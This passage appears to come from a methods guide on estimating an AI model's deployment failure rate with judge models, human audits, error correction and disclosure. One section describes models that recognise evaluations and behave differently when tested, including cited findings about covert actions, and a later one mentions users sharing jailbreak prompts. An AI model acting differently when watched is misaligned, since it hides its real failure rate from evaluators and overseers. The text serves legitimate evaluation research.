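A simpler solution is to have a person read every flagged response. Under Neyman allocation, the judge in the example would flag about 43 of the 2,000 responses, and reading those 43 removes all the false positives. The evaluator then divides the confirmed failure rate by the judge's recall to account for the failures the judge missed.

Suppose a human check costs as much as 20 automatically judged probes. With money for 2,000 such probes from random traffic, the evaluator could run about 1,650 and have people read the 18 or so responses that the judge flags. If the judge's recall is known, the standard error of the estimated failure rate is 0.0007. Having a person label every response would leave only 95 probes and a standard error of 0.0028. In this example, reading only some of the flagged responses to pay for more probes is worthwhile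 only if one human check costs more than about 1,400 probes.

Misses are harder to deal with. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a paper on using model labels in social science, explains that the flagged group is small enough to check, whereas the misses are spread thinly through a very large group. In the example, a random sample of 300 unflagged responses would almost certainly contain no missed failures, but finding none would still be consistent with misses of up to 1% of traffic. The paper recommends sampling both groups and concentrating the unflagged checks where misses seem most likely. To weight the results of those checks, the evaluator needs to know the probability with which each response was selected.

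An audit of a database-query benchmark in *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) shows how much the unflagged group can matter. People checked all 73 reference answers that an AI had flagged as defective and confirmed defects in 40. They also sampled unflagged answers and found defects in 8 of 40 from one group. Three quarters of the variance of the overall estimate came from another group, which the earlier checks had never examined.

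The evaluator can also measure the judge's recall on failures that a red team has already found. If the judge flags 90 of 100, the uncertainty about recall adds only about 3% to the relative error. But known failures may be unusually easy to recognise. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns in AI agents handling transactions. In one batch the judge reported no failures, and the paper points out that no correction can turn such a result into a bound without human data.

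Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing the human labels between safe and failing responses when an evaluator does use the Rogan–Gladen correction. In the example, the rule gives 29 safe responses for every failing one. However, it assumes the judge is accurate enough that the share it flags is close to the true failure rate. Minimising the variance formula directly gives about 440 safe responses for every failing one.

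A judge's error rates on one set of responses may not apply to another. Broadwater and Broadwater's judge agreed with a person on 80% of 200 responses. Its recall was 76.0%, and 81.1% of its flags were correct, which implies a false-positive rate of about 16%. But the judge flagged only 0.63% of all responses from Gemma, so its false-positive rate there can't have been much above 0.6%. Using the 16% to correct the Gemma result would have given a negative failure rate. Nearly half of the 200 responses were failures, and the safe ones were probably harder to judge than most.

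The Rogan–Gladen correction works even when the share of failures differs between the calibration set and the set being evaluated, as Lee and colleagues show, but only if the judge makes errors at the same rates in both. Fiedler found a case in which reusing the judge's error rates from one model for another reversed which model appeared to be better. Human audits of a random sample avoid this assumption. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* reports simulations in which the intervals were valid even when all the judges failed together on about 8% of cases. Poor judges only increased the number of human labels needed.

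Whichever correction is used, the interval should include the uncertainty about the judge's error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this by redrawing both error rates, along with the data, in each of 10,000 bootstrap rounds. Its judge correctly identified 61 of 70 positive cases and 91 of 94 negative ones. For rare failures, an interval computed this way would show that the calibration set was too small, because 3 errors in 94 are compatible with a false-positive rate anywhere from 0.7% to 9%.

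### Models that recognise a test

If a model recognises half of the probes as tests and never fails on those, the measured failure rate will be half the true one, however many probes the evaluator runs. The bias can also go the other way. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well leading models recognise tests, notes that a model may behave well because someone is testing it, or badly because it thinks its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

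*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises mixed evidence on how much evaluation awareness affects model behaviour. When asked, leading models can tell test transcripts from real use at rates well above chance. In one experiment, adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. In another, on open-weight reasoning models, the effect on answers was small at most. Evaluators therefore have to measure the resulting bias for each model and kind of failure.

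*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls test recognition "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument". Developers can compare how often a model mentions being tested during evaluations and in real traffic. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) did this with a model judge. On one set of safety evaluations, Beam mentioned being tested about as often as it did on deployment prompts, except in the jailbreak evaluation. The report adds that a model's not mentioning a test isn't evidence that it hasn't noticed one.

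If a model recognises too many of the probes as tests, the estimate is worthless. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often. When recognition is less common, the evaluator can at least report how much it could change the result. If the model might recognise up to half of the probes and behave perfectly on them, an upper bound of 0.004 on the failure rate becomes 0.008.

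### Traffic, users and models that change

An estimate also goes out of date. If cell D grew to 2% of traffic and cell A shrank by the same amount, the overall failure rate would rise from 0.00075 to 0.0043 even if the model didn't change. Readers can recalculate the overall rate for new traffic if the report gives the results for each cell, but this doesn't account for changes within a cell. Eshra and colleagues found that their failure probabilities varied substantially with the prompt distribution, and say these figures are not estimates of how often failures occur in deployment.

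Users who want a harmful response make this worse by looking for prompts that work and sharing them. If they raised the failure rate in cell D from 20% to 60%, the overall rate would double even if the cell's share of traffic stayed the same. The evaluator can't predict this from past traffic, so they should report results for attacks separately from the estimate for ordinary use.

The evaluator should make a new estimate after each model update. They would need about 31,000 random probes of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that the failure rate had doubled from 0.00075. With 2,000 probes, similar results before and after an update are weak evidence that the rate stayed the same. An update to the judge can also change the measured rate, so the evaluator should have the new judge label some of the old responses.

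### What to disclose

Assuming that people confirmed the failures and the judge missed none, a defensible summary of the typical run might read: "The estimated failure rate is 0.06%, based on 26 failures in 2,000 probes, with a 95% upper bound of 0.4%. Most of the gap between the estimate and the upper bound comes from everyday questions, which make up 90% of traffic and produced no failures in 1,275 probes."

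The full report should also give:

- the definition of a failure, the model version, its system prompt, tools and sampling settings, and the dates of the probes
- each cell's share of traffic, with the source and period of the traffic data
- the number of probes, flags and confirmed failures in each cell
- the cells with no probes and their combined share of traffic
- the allocation rule, any minimum per cell or random reserve, and whether early results influenced later probes
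- any prior, the evidence for it, and the upper bound without it
- the judge's recall and false-positive rate, with the number of human labels behind each and the model and kinds of input they came from
- the interval method, whether its bounds are one-sided or two-sided, and how it treats cells without failures
- how often the model mentioned being tested, compared with real traffic
- the changes in traffic, model or judge after which the estimate should no longer be used
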